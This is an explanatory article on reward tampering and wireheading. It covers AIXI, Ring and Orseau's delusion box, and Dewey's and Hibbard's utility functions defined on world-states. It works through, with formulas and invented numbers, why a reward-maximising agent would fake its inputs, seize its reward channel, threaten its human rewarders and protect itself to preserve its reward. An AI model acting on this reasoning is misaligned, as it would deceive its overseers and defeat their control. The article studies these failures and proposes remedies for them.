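# Utility over world-states versus reward signals: why an agent may secure the signal instead of the outcome

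## What an agent's goal can be defined on

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The people who build an agent usually care about the state of those surroundings, such as whether a floor is clean, but they have to convey that goal through the agent's inputs, for instance as a number that goes up when the floor looks clean. An agent that can influence its own inputs might raise the number without cleaning the floor, and a more capable agent has more ways of doing so. Researchers have studied this possibility under names including reward tampering, wireheading and self-delusion. The main alternative they have proposed is to define the agent's goal on states of the world, as the agent's own model represents them, and to treat the inputs only as evidence about those states.

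### The agent and its environment

Most of this work starts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard textbook account. In its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent acts at each step, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, changes and sends back some representation of its new state and a single number, the reward.

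An agent at work in a house or on the internet sees much less than the full state. Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, observed that getting usable states out of bare observations was still an art that cost designers considerable effort. So the general setting needs a few more terms. Call everything the agent receives at time step $t$ its percept, $e_t$. It has two parts, an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, say) and the reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far:

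$$h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$$

Behind the percepts lies the world-state $s_t$, which the agent may never see whole. Each action moves the world from one state to the next with some probability, and the new state determines, perhaps with some noise, which percept arrives. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks the next action from the history. Once the policy is fixed, every possible course of events $\omega$ has a probability, and the expected value of the policy is an average over them:

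$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid \pi)\, G(\omega)$$

$G(\omega)$ is the goal's score for a course of events $\omega$, which contains states, actions, observations and rewards. Designers can define $G$ in terms of any of these.

### Rewards, percepts, states

Reinforcement learning defines $G$ as the sum of the rewards, $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m$, where $m$ is the last step. Sutton and Barto's chapter generalises this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal". Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, took the word "received" literally and concluded that such an agent's goal is high expected reward, that this does not match human goals, and that very capable agents of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to people.

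A designer could instead let $G$ be any function of the history, $G = u(h_m)$. The sum of rewards is one such function. Another could ignore the reward and count the camera images in which the floor looks clean. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a proposal to replace the sum of rewards in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, with a utility function over the whole sequence of actions and observations. The post objects that this function still takes in only what the agent can see, while the designers care about what happens outside the agent.

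The objection holds for functions of images alone, but it is slightly too strong in general, because a history also contains the agent's actions. A function of the history can therefore distinguish an agent that swept the floor from one that covered the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, some history function gives reward only for following that policy. The paper also notes that this function would be nearly useless, since anyone able to write it down could program the policy directly.

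The remaining option is to define $G$ on the world: $G = U(s_m)$, where $U$ is a utility function over world-states. A goal of this sort is an environmental goal. The agent cannot look up $s_m$, so it has to estimate it with a world model, its learned account of what causes its percepts and how its actions change those causes. What it maximises is then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h_m] = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h_m)\, U(s)$$

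In the model, the state is a latent variable, which the agent infers from percepts and does not observe directly. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent's beliefs still hold no more information than the history they are based on. If the percepts never carry information about the dirt under the sofa, defining utility on that dirt will not help. Defining utility on the state does help when the agent could cover the lens, because a good enough model predicts that this would change the image but not the floor.

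### Two functions of the same state

Textbooks often write reward as a function of the state, $R(s)$, which obscures this difference by making reward look like a goal about the world. The learner receives a number as its reward, not the function $R$, which is someone's description of how that number is produced.

The state $s$ in $R(s)$ includes the device that reports on the floor as well as the floor itself. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensing hardware. The state must also contain every fact about the past that makes a difference to the future (the Markov property). If the wire that carries the reward has come loose, future rewards depend on that, so the state has to include the loose wire.

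Sutton and Barto stipulate that the computation of reward is always external to the agent, because it defines the task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is harmless for a chess program that cannot change the code that computes its score, but for a robot that shares a building with the computer that calculates its reward, it is a factual assumption that could be false.

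It helps to split the state in two. Let $s = (x, d)$, where $x$ is the thing the designers care about and $d$ is the condition of everything that lies between $x$ and the number the agent receives. Then

$$U(s) = x, \qquad R(s) = f_d(x)$$

The intended utility depends on $x$ alone. The delivered reward is $f_d(x)$, the result of passing $x$ through the reward channel, which is the path by which the reward signal reaches the agent. While the channel works properly, $f_d(x) = x$ and the two functions agree. If someone rigs the channel so that $f_d(x) = 1$ for every $x$, the delivered reward no longer depends on $x$.

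In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that every true reward there is observed as 1, the maximum. They also considered assuming that true and observed reward never differ by more than a small amount, but noted that all their examples break this assumption. A learner that averages out noise is no safer, because the sensor's reading in the shower is wrong every time.

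An agent cannot tell which of the two functions its designers meant by collecting more data under ordinary conditions, because both functions give the same numbers there. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent left to work out what a large reward refers to may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

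### One apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, gives an example in which designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room. A person also watches the room and presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate, which sends the agent a reward. As long as the presses coincide with apricots on the plate, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to place the apricot.

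Between the apricot and the reward there is a chain (the person's eyes, the button, the wiring, the agent's input), and the agent could interfere at four places:

- It makes a cheap fake apricot that fools the person, who presses the button in good faith.
- It gains control of the button.
- It changes the link between button and input, so that an untouched button registers as a press.
- It gains control of the input itself and supplies the reward there.

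In each case, the agent gets the reward even though there is no apricot on the plate. Closer watching by the person would help against the fake but not against the wiring. The extreme form of input control is called a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite all its percepts before it receives them.

Arbital also gives the case a general form. It describes the environment with variables $E_1, \dots, E_n$, where $E_1$ stands for the apricot. During early training, the designers keep the agent's outputs within a narrow range, where the variables from $E_{m+1}$ to $E_n$ stay at zero. As long as they do, reward equals $E_1$. When the range later widens, some of those variables can take other values, and some of the new settings yield reward more easily and without an apricot. The entry predicts that ordinary training methods would produce apricots at first and the easier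 interventions afterwards. It labels the problem untested, so no result supports this prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person watches through the same camera as the agent, and the agent gets one attempt at one of two actions. It can try to place an apricot on the plate. Its arm drops the fruit one time in ten, so with probability 0.90 the apricot lands on the plate and the agent receives a reward of 1. Or it can hold up to the lens a picture of an apricot on a plate. The picture slips one time in a hundred, so the agent receives the reward with probability 0.99, but the real plate stays empty whether or not the picture slips.

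| Goal defined on | Expected value of placing the apricot | Expected value of showing the picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the reward signal (1 if the reward arrives) | 0.90 | 0.99 | picture |
| percepts (1 if the image shows an apricot on the plate) | 0.90 | 0.99 | picture |
| world-states (1 if an apricot is on the plate) | 0.90 | 0 | apricot |

All three agents can have the same world model and correctly predict that the picture leaves the plate empty. The reward maximiser disregards the empty plate because it adds up only rewards, not because it has the facts wrong.

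The reward maximiser's choice also depends on how likely each option is to produce reward. If the picture worked only 85 times in a hundred, the reward maximiser would place the apricot, and an observer could not tell it from an agent whose goal was the apricot. Good behaviour when cheating is hard is therefore weak evidence about which function an agent maximises. The agent with the world-state goal would still place the apricot if its arm succeeded one time in a hundred, because its expected utility would be 0.01, compared with 0 for the picture. This assumes that the agent's model distinguishes apricots from pictures of apricots, and that its designers managed to attach $U$ to the fruit, which is hard because it requires specifying a state inside a learned model.

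### Tampering and misspecification

The rule for rewarding the apricot agent was sound: press the button when there is an apricot on the plate. The failure came from interference with how the reward was produced and delivered, which is called reward tampering. When a reward is misspecified, by contrast, the rule works as built but measures the wrong thing.

In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues describe in the 2017 paper, an agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The designers had chosen a score that did not track winning, and the agent earned it without changing how it was calculated. Some versions of Super Mario, by contrast, have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle tamper with the score by using this bug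 to set it directly.

Better scoring would have fixed the boat race. Sutton and Barto similarly advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning, since one rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game. But improving the scoring rule doesn't help once the agent can write the score itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats misspecification separately from this kind of tampering. It defines a true reward $r^*$, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is too complex to write down exactly, and a proxy $\hat r$, which the designer might obtain from a data set of choices between pairs of partial trajectories. The agent optimises $\hat r$ itself, so these definitions include no reward delivery step for it to interfere with, but the two rewards can still differ.

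The line between misspecification and tampering is not always clear. When an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera still shows what is in front of it, so one could blame the rule "reward apricots in the image" and call the case misspecification. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, count it as tampering with the input to the reward function. Their test is whether the agent has changed the relation between the observation and the features that matter for the task beyond the range the designers intended. The picture counts as tampering by that test, but the lagoon does not. They also concede that tampering with the input is one way of gaming a misspecified reward, so the categories overlap. The earlier corruption functions cover the lagoon, the shower and a hijacked reward channel alike, which is convenient for proving theorems but does not distinguish these cases by what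 the agent did to get its reward.

Wireheading, the older word for seizing the signal, has its origins in experiments on animals. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University noticed that rats kept returning to the spot where they had received electrical stimulation to a part of the brain. They then trained rats to press a lever for it. In later experiments, rats that had access to food and stimulation for only a limited time each day passed up the food to the point of starvation. In Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s, human addicts called "wireheads" feed current to their own pleasure centres, and AI researchers borrowed the term.

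The human counterpart is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), a hypothetical device that would give its users any experiences they liked. Nozick thought people had reason to refuse it, partly because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. People may be less consistent about this than he supposed. When Felipe De Brigard asked American undergraduates to imagine they were already in such a machine, and told them nothing about their real lives, only 54% wanted to disconnect.

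## Why a capable reward maximiser would fake its inputs (from 2005)

The reward maximiser in the apricot example chose the picture because the invented numbers gave it the higher reward. To show that capable reward maximisers in general would behave this way, researchers needed an exact description of one, and most started from AIXI. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in a 2000 report and described it fully in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The model has unlimited computing power, so a lack of it cannot explain any behaviour its designers did not intend.

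### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the environment as a computer program $q$ that the agent does not know. The program takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts, including the rewards. AIXI starts by giving every possible program a weight that depends on its length $\ell(q)$ in bits:

$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. Simpler explanations therefore start with more weight, but every computable explanation starts with some. AIXI learns only by elimination: whenever a percept arrives, it drops every program that would have produced a different one. It can handle noisy environments the same way, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them.

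At step $k$, AIXI picks its action by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, and AIXI uses this total as the probability of that course of events. The bracket contains the reward still to come. Working backwards from the last step $m$, AIXI averages over the percepts, which it cannot choose, and picks the action with the highest expected reward at each step.

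The goal enters this formula only through the bracket. A program $q$ might simulate the room, the apricot and the person at the button in detail, and AIXI would use all of it to predict rewards, but no term in the formula assigns value to the simulated apricot itself. Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares the whole computation to trying to raise some bars on a screen by any available means, without connecting the bars to anything in the environment.

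Hutter made reward the agent's goal because people would eventually be its environment and, he wrote, "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Rewards let people do that for as long as they determine the rewards.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with the weights above. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds, in each of which the first action determines whether the agent receives maximal reward forever or none. The right action in one world is the wrong one in the other, so no agent can do well in both.

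AIXI is also uncomputable, so programmers can only approximate it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a very simple form of poker without being given the rules.

### Human goals as a means to reward

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey objects that human goals are at most instrumental for a reward maximiser. Engineers can arrange for the agent to receive reward when a person is satisfied, which makes satisfying the person a good way to get reward. But this arrangement is part of the environment, so the agent's actions can change it. If a plan that breaks the link between satisfaction and reward leads to more expected reward, the agent will follow that plan. A more intelligent agent finds more such plans and carries them out more reliably, so added intelligence helps it separate its rewards from human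 goals.

Heinisch points out that, besides the four interventions in the apricot example, an agent could threaten the person at the button or have someone else take their place. Using a small computer to calculate the reward instead doesn't remove the problem, since the agent might reprogram the computer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise concludes that controlling the signal is a better strategy for AIXI than working out what the person giving the rewards wants.

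Dewey argued that an agent that rewards itself would not be harmless even after fixing its reward at the maximum, because it would keep acquiring resources to protect that reward. It would do this because its goal is to maximise the sum of its future rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 per step and plans a million steps ahead. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone permanently stops the reward, the agent can expect a total of about 10,000. Reducing that risk to 1 in 100,000 raises the expected total to about 100,000, even though the reward per step stays the same.

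Hutter had considered tampering much earlier and was less worried about it. In 2003 he accepted that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and considered this a problem with any intelligence superior to humans. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival, and he compared this with most people's avoidance of hard drugs. In 2012 he still answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would take drugs in this sense, but referred readers to a paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that reached a different conclusion.

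### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers have in mind. The delusion box stands between that world and the agent. At each step:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a'_t \rangle$. The second part, $a'_t$, is an ordinary action in the inner environment, and $d_t$ is a program for the box.
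2. The inner environment responds to $a'_t$ with a percept $e'_t$.
3. The box runs the program on this percept, and the agent receives the result, $e_t = d_t(e'_t)$.

At first the box runs the identity function, which leaves percepts unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. In the earlier notation, where the delivered reward was $f_d(x)$ and $d$ was the condition of the reward channel, the box lets the agent choose $d$ at every step.

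Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that plan ahead the way AIXI does. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to each future step.

| Agent | Utility at a given step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest percept | all steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts so far meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | all steps, each half as much as the one before |
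| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept, otherwise 0 | all steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | minus the prior probability of the history | one distant step |

### When the reward seeker switches

Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it would earn without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

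Suppose the agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this works. If it doesn't, the agent gets at worst nothing. The average value of trying is therefore at least

$$v_{\text{box}} \ge P(DB)\cdot 1$$

Now suppose the agent works honestly. If the box exists, it earns $\bar r$. If there is no box, Ring and Orseau generously allow it the highest reward possible, which is 1. The value of honest work is therefore at most

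$$v_{\text{honest}} \le P(DB)\,\bar r + (1-P(DB)) = 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r)$$

The box is certain to be the better choice when the first bound exceeds the second:

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67, and with $\bar r = 0.9$ it is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. An agent that gets more reward from honest work therefore has to be more confident that the box exists. But the threshold stays below 1 for every $\bar r$ below 1, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that exploration can bring $P(DB)$ arbitrarily close to 1. Designers could remove the incentive by always giving the maximum reward, but then the reward would carry no information about what they wanted.

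The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches. The agent might switch much sooner, because both bounds favour honest work. Suppose honest work yields a reward of $\bar r$ per step whether or not there is a box. If the agent loses all future reward after a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile when $P(DB) > \bar r$. If it loses only one step's reward out of $m$ steps, and learns that there is no box, the condition is $P(DB) > \bar r/(m-(m-1)\bar r)$. The last two rows below use these invented conditions, with $m = 1{,}000$.

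| Assumption | Threshold at $\bar r = 0.5$ | Threshold at $\bar r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's bounds | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| A failed attempt costs all future reward | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A failed attempt costs one step's reward | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The penalty for a failed attempt matters far more here than the reward for honest work. If the penalty is small, an agent with a long future should try the box even when it thinks the chance of success is below 1%.

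As Hibbard points out, the argument applies to any agent that plans this way, whatever its prior beliefs about the environment, so it does not depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs.

### Removing the reward number

Removing the reward number does not necessarily stop an agent from faking its inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward number, but it also uses the delusion box.

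Its goal might be to see an apricot on a plate. Because each step counts half as much as the one before, reaching the goal after $n$ steps is worth $2^{-n}$. Let $n_{\text{fake}}$ be the length of the shortest sequence of percepts that would meet the goal, and $n_{\text{real}}$ the number of steps the agent would need to bring about such percepts without the box. Faking them is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n_{\text{fake}}}$, while honest work is worth at most $2^{-n_{\text{real}}}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

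$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n_{\text{fake}}-n_{\text{real}}}$$

If three percepts would meet the goal and honest work takes ten steps, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. The agent should then try to use the box even if it thinks the box probably doesn't exist. The threshold reaches 1 only when faking takes as many steps as honest work.

The box works on this agent because the agent's utility is a function of its percepts, $g(e_1, \dots, e_t)$, and the box can produce any percepts, faking a camera image as easily as a reward. The goal seeker is worse off than the reward seeker in one respect, because it has to replace what it sees with false images, while the reward seeker can change a single number and still see the world accurately.

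The prediction-seeking agent also blinds itself. In Ring and Orseau's argument, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the programs still possible, so identifying a program, or a class of programs, with prior weight $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ mistakes. The class of all environments with a delusion box has more weight than the one true environment. If the class had a weight of 1/8 and the true environment 1/1,024, the agent would need about three mistakes to become convinced that there was a box and about ten to learn how the world worked. Well before the tenth mistake, it could have the box show it something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

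### The agent that leaves the box alone

An endless row of zeros is useless to the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the combined prior weight of all programs consistent with the history, so it does best by ruling out as many of those programs as it can. If it sets the box to output zeros, every environment that contains a box will show zeros, so the zeros rule out none of them. To tell those environments apart, the agent has to let percepts from the inner environment through.

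Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", so it might still experiment with the box. They argue this for an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect an agent that has to learn the environment to act similarly.

It also matters that the box runs deterministic programs, because a box that could generate random numbers would give the agent an endless supply of percepts it could not predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this weakness in any noisy environment, where an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise and stops trying to find out which environment it is in. A later version of the knowledge seeker instead maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in, and random noise contains no such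 information.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four agents that behaved as designed. This solution is hard to accept for anyone who wants the agent to do something in particular, because it would place an apricot on a plate only if it expected to learn something by doing so. Hibbard similarly objected that the agent's utility function was too specialised for the variety of agents people would want to build.

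### When the environment can change the agent

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The code is now stored in the inner environment, although an infinitely fast computer outside that environment runs it. Each action now includes a third part, the agent's proposal for its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run.

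The paper considers a special case with only two possible versions of the agent, the original reward seeker and a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. As long as its code is intact, an optimal reward seeker has the box deliver a reward of 1. If the environment turns it into the simpleton, it receives 0. So the reward is 1 at exactly those steps when the code is intact.

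An agent whose only goal is survival has a utility of 1 whenever its original code is in place and 0 otherwise. Its utility equals the reward seeker's at every step, so the two agents act alike. What the designers meant to reward therefore has no effect on what the reward seeker does.

This also weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs. Drug users may avoid hard drugs because they know the drugs will harm them, but the box need not harm the reward seeker. The box can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the percept alone, so the agent can still reason and notice threats. The rats that starved at the lever are also a poor model for this agent, because an agent that plans far enough ahead would stop to eat.

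The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder choice because the box hides information they might need to stay safe. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first look for a state in which it could use the box undisturbed, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge seeker also has a reason to survive, since it must be intact to learn anything. But its behaviour does not reduce to survival, because it could be intact and still have nothing new to learn.

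Ring and Orseau argue for the equivalence with survival only for an agent that already knows its environment, with two possible versions of its code and a box that is always available. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard accepted their conclusions but also noted that the arguments were not complete proofs despite their formal style. The arguments rest on several assumptions that might not hold for an actual machine.

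An agent has to plan far enough ahead for taking over a real reward channel to be worthwhile. The delusion box takes no effort to reach, but taking over a real channel might require a long period of work without any reward. If the takeover takes $k$ steps and then yields a reward of 1 per step, an agent with $m$ steps to go gets more reward that way only if $m - k > m\bar r$, so $m > k/(1-\bar r)$. For $k = 100$, the agent has to look more than 1,000 steps ahead if $\bar r = 0.9$, and more than 200 if $\bar r = 0.5$. An agent with the same goal but a shorter horizon would keep working honestly.

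The agent also needs an accurate model of the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for $P(DB)$ to be as high as the argument requires, but elsewhere in the paper they give a reason to doubt this. Using a method that Orseau had already applied to AIXI, they argue that in some environments an agent whose goal is survival will permanently stop trying an action it considers too risky, so it would never discover that the danger had passed. An agent that regarded the wiring as dangerous might never learn that it could control its reward.

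*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of several agents of this kind, includes a grid with a tile that lets an agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, roughly $10^{16}$. Once an agent's model includes the tile, no amount of ordinary reward on the grid can match that. But the programmers put the tile there for the agent to find, so the demonstration doesn't show how readily an agent would discover a form of tampering that nobody had built for it.

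Everything so far also assumes that the agent's goal depends only on its percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker takes no account of its own actions. A utility function over the whole history could assign zero to any history in which $d_t$, the program the agent sends to the box, is anything except the identity program. This would work for the delusion box, because its designers know which part of the action controls it. In a real building, they would have to list in advance every way of reaching the wiring. Dewey and Hibbard proposed more general remedies, in which the agent calculates utility from what it has inferred and not directly from the reward it receives. An analysis of AIXI cannot establish whether training a neural network on rewards gives it the goal of maximising them.

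Protecting its utility function from change would not stop a reward seeker from using the delusion box, because the box leaves that function unchanged. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent will avoid changing its utility function because it judges the change by its current function. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent both foresees the consequences and evaluates the future with its current utility function. But a reward seeker's goal is high received reward both before and after it uses the box, and the box increases that reward, so protecting the goal preserves the agent's reason to tamper.

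AIXI also has a limitation as a model of a machine in the world. It considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore does not consider environments that contain another AIXI. For the same reason, AIXI cannot represent its own reasoning as something that happens inside the world.

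The basic tampering argument still holds, because the box is outside the agent and an ordinary program can describe it. AIXI could also predict that its rewards would fall to zero if somebody cut the wire, so Dewey's point about protecting the reward does not require the agent to have a model of itself. Protecting its own survival in the full sense does require one. AIXI's formula assumes that it will keep choosing actions until step $m$ whatever happens to its hardware, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists the impossibility of death among the framework's assumptions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state such failures exactly and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

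## Computing utility from a learned model of the world (from 2011)

AIXI may model a room in great detail, but it uses that model only to predict rewards. Dewey and Hibbard proposed agents that also use the model to work out what a course of events is worth.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* proposes the observation-utility maximiser. It plans ahead as AIXI does, but it applies a utility function to the whole history, including its own actions, instead of adding up rewards. The function treats observations as evidence about the world. Despite its name, then, the agent doesn't value certain observations for themselves, and it lacks that reason to use the delusion box. The value $u(h_m)$ is $\mathbb{E}[U\mid h_m]$, the average value of the possible world-states given the history. For the apricot agent, $u$ is the probability that an apricot is on the plate, given everything the agent has done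 and received.

Designers must supply $U$ before the agent starts. Heinisch considers this strictly harder than specifying rewards, because a utility function can always represent a reward system but the designers must know the function ahead of time. Dewey's value learners are meant to relax this requirement by starting with an unknown utility function and learning about it from evidence.

### Rewriting the goal, the memory or the sensors

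Dewey argued that an observation-utility maximiser would not rewrite its utility function, its memories or its sensors. His reasons rest on different assumptions.

Suppose the apricot agent could replace $U$ with a function that always returns 1. It would predict that its later self would leave the plate empty, and its present $U$ assigns 0 to an empty plate, so it would reject the replacement. This assumes that the agent judges the future by its present $U$ and foresees how the change would affect its later behaviour.

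The argument about memory is similar. When an agent considers planting a false memory of placing the apricot, it scores the history it predicts will really happen, which includes the edit, even though it would be content with an empty plate afterwards. The formula treats $h_m$ as a complete record that nothing can alter, but in a machine the record is a file, and the agent's later decisions depend on the file's contents. So the agent also has to foresee the damage that a false record would do. An agent that plans as if its memory will always be intact, as AIXI does, would see neither harm nor benefit in the edit.

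Dewey argues that tampering with sensors leaves evidence in the history, so a well-designed utility function will treat the percepts that come after it as unreliable. This works only if the history includes the agent's actions and the model is right about how those actions affect the sensors.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the actions. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that an apricot is on the plate, and it holds the picture up to the camera. The camera will now show an apricot with probability 0.99 whether or not there is one behind the picture. Once the image appears, Bayes' rule gives

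$$P(\text{apricot}\mid \text{image, picture}) = \frac{0.2\times 0.99}{0.2\times 0.99+0.8\times 0.99}=0.2$$

The estimate hasn't changed. An agent that ignored its own actions and assumed the camera was working normally would expect such an image with probability 0.95 if the apricot is there and 0.05 if it isn't. Its estimate would rise to $0.19/0.23$, or about 0.83, and it would rate showing the picture as an excellent plan.

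The same reasoning covers every form of tampering that the model represents correctly. For any action $a$ after a history $h_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(h_m)\mid h_k,a\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[U(s_m)\mid h_k,a\big]$$

This is the law of total expectation. An agent's forecast of its own later estimate equals its forecast of the thing it is estimating, as long as it uses the same probabilities for both. So it can't expect an action to raise the estimate unless it also expects the action to improve the world. The designers don't have to list the forbidden ways of reaching the camera or penalize each one. But the equation is about the agent's beliefs, and it holds even when those beliefs are wrong.

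### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard made the learning of the model an explicit part of the utility function. He models the environment as a program $q$ with internal states and some randomness. The agent first infers the program that best explains its history:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\,P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. With $q=\lambda(h)$ fixed, the agent computes utility from what may have happened inside that program:

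$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible sequence of internal states, which are latent variables. The sum weights the value of each sequence by its probability given the history.

At the start, the agent has no model and so no states to value. Hibbard gives it a temporary training utility function that makes it learn about the environment until some step $M$, when it switches to the intended utility function. He suggests that the agent could set $M$ itself by checking how well its model predicts, and that in realistic settings it should keep learning after the switch. The designers define the intended utility function in advance using descriptions that the agent later matches to structures in its model.

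This approach won't work if the designers know nothing about the environment, since they would not know what to describe. Hibbard replied that the alternatives also require knowledge, because a reward signal that accurately guides an agent's actions already contains a great deal of information about the environment.

Because his agent uses a single program, it can ignore risks that it would count if it averaged over programs. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a program in which polishing the lens leaves the camera accurate, and 0.4 to one in which polishing ruins the camera. If it keeps only the more probable program, it ignores the 40% chance of ruining the camera, which an agent that averages over both would take into account.

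### An agent paid for guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three variables, each true or false. At every step they change as follows, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true":

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

The rule for $s$ is noisy. With probability 0.01, $s_t$ takes the opposite value.

The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. At each step it guesses $r$, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. It has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. The agent's actions do not affect $s$, $r$ or $v$.

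Hibbard first argues that the agent would learn these rules during training. Its two observations usually repeat a cycle of seven combinations. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle has usually continued in the meantime, so the position in the cycle must be stored somewhere other than in the observations. Hibbard wrote a short program to test all 1,458 candidate rules of the simplest suitable kind. Only two reproduced the cycle, and they were the same rule with its inputs swapped. He calls this an argument, not a proof, because coincidences in the noise could mislead the agent. The agent must also experiment with the delusion box during training, or it would not know what the switch does.

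Once the agent has the model, blinding itself lowers its utility. Hibbard's proof needs only the direction of this effect, but his rules also determine its size. With the switch off, the agent saw $s_{t-1}$ one step ago, and $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$, so its guess is certain to be right. With the switch on, it has to run the rules forward from the last thing it saw, and it misses any random flips of $s$ along the way. One missed flip makes the guess wrong, a second makes it right again, and so on. If $m$ independent chances of a flip bear on the guess, the agent is right when an even number of flips occurred:

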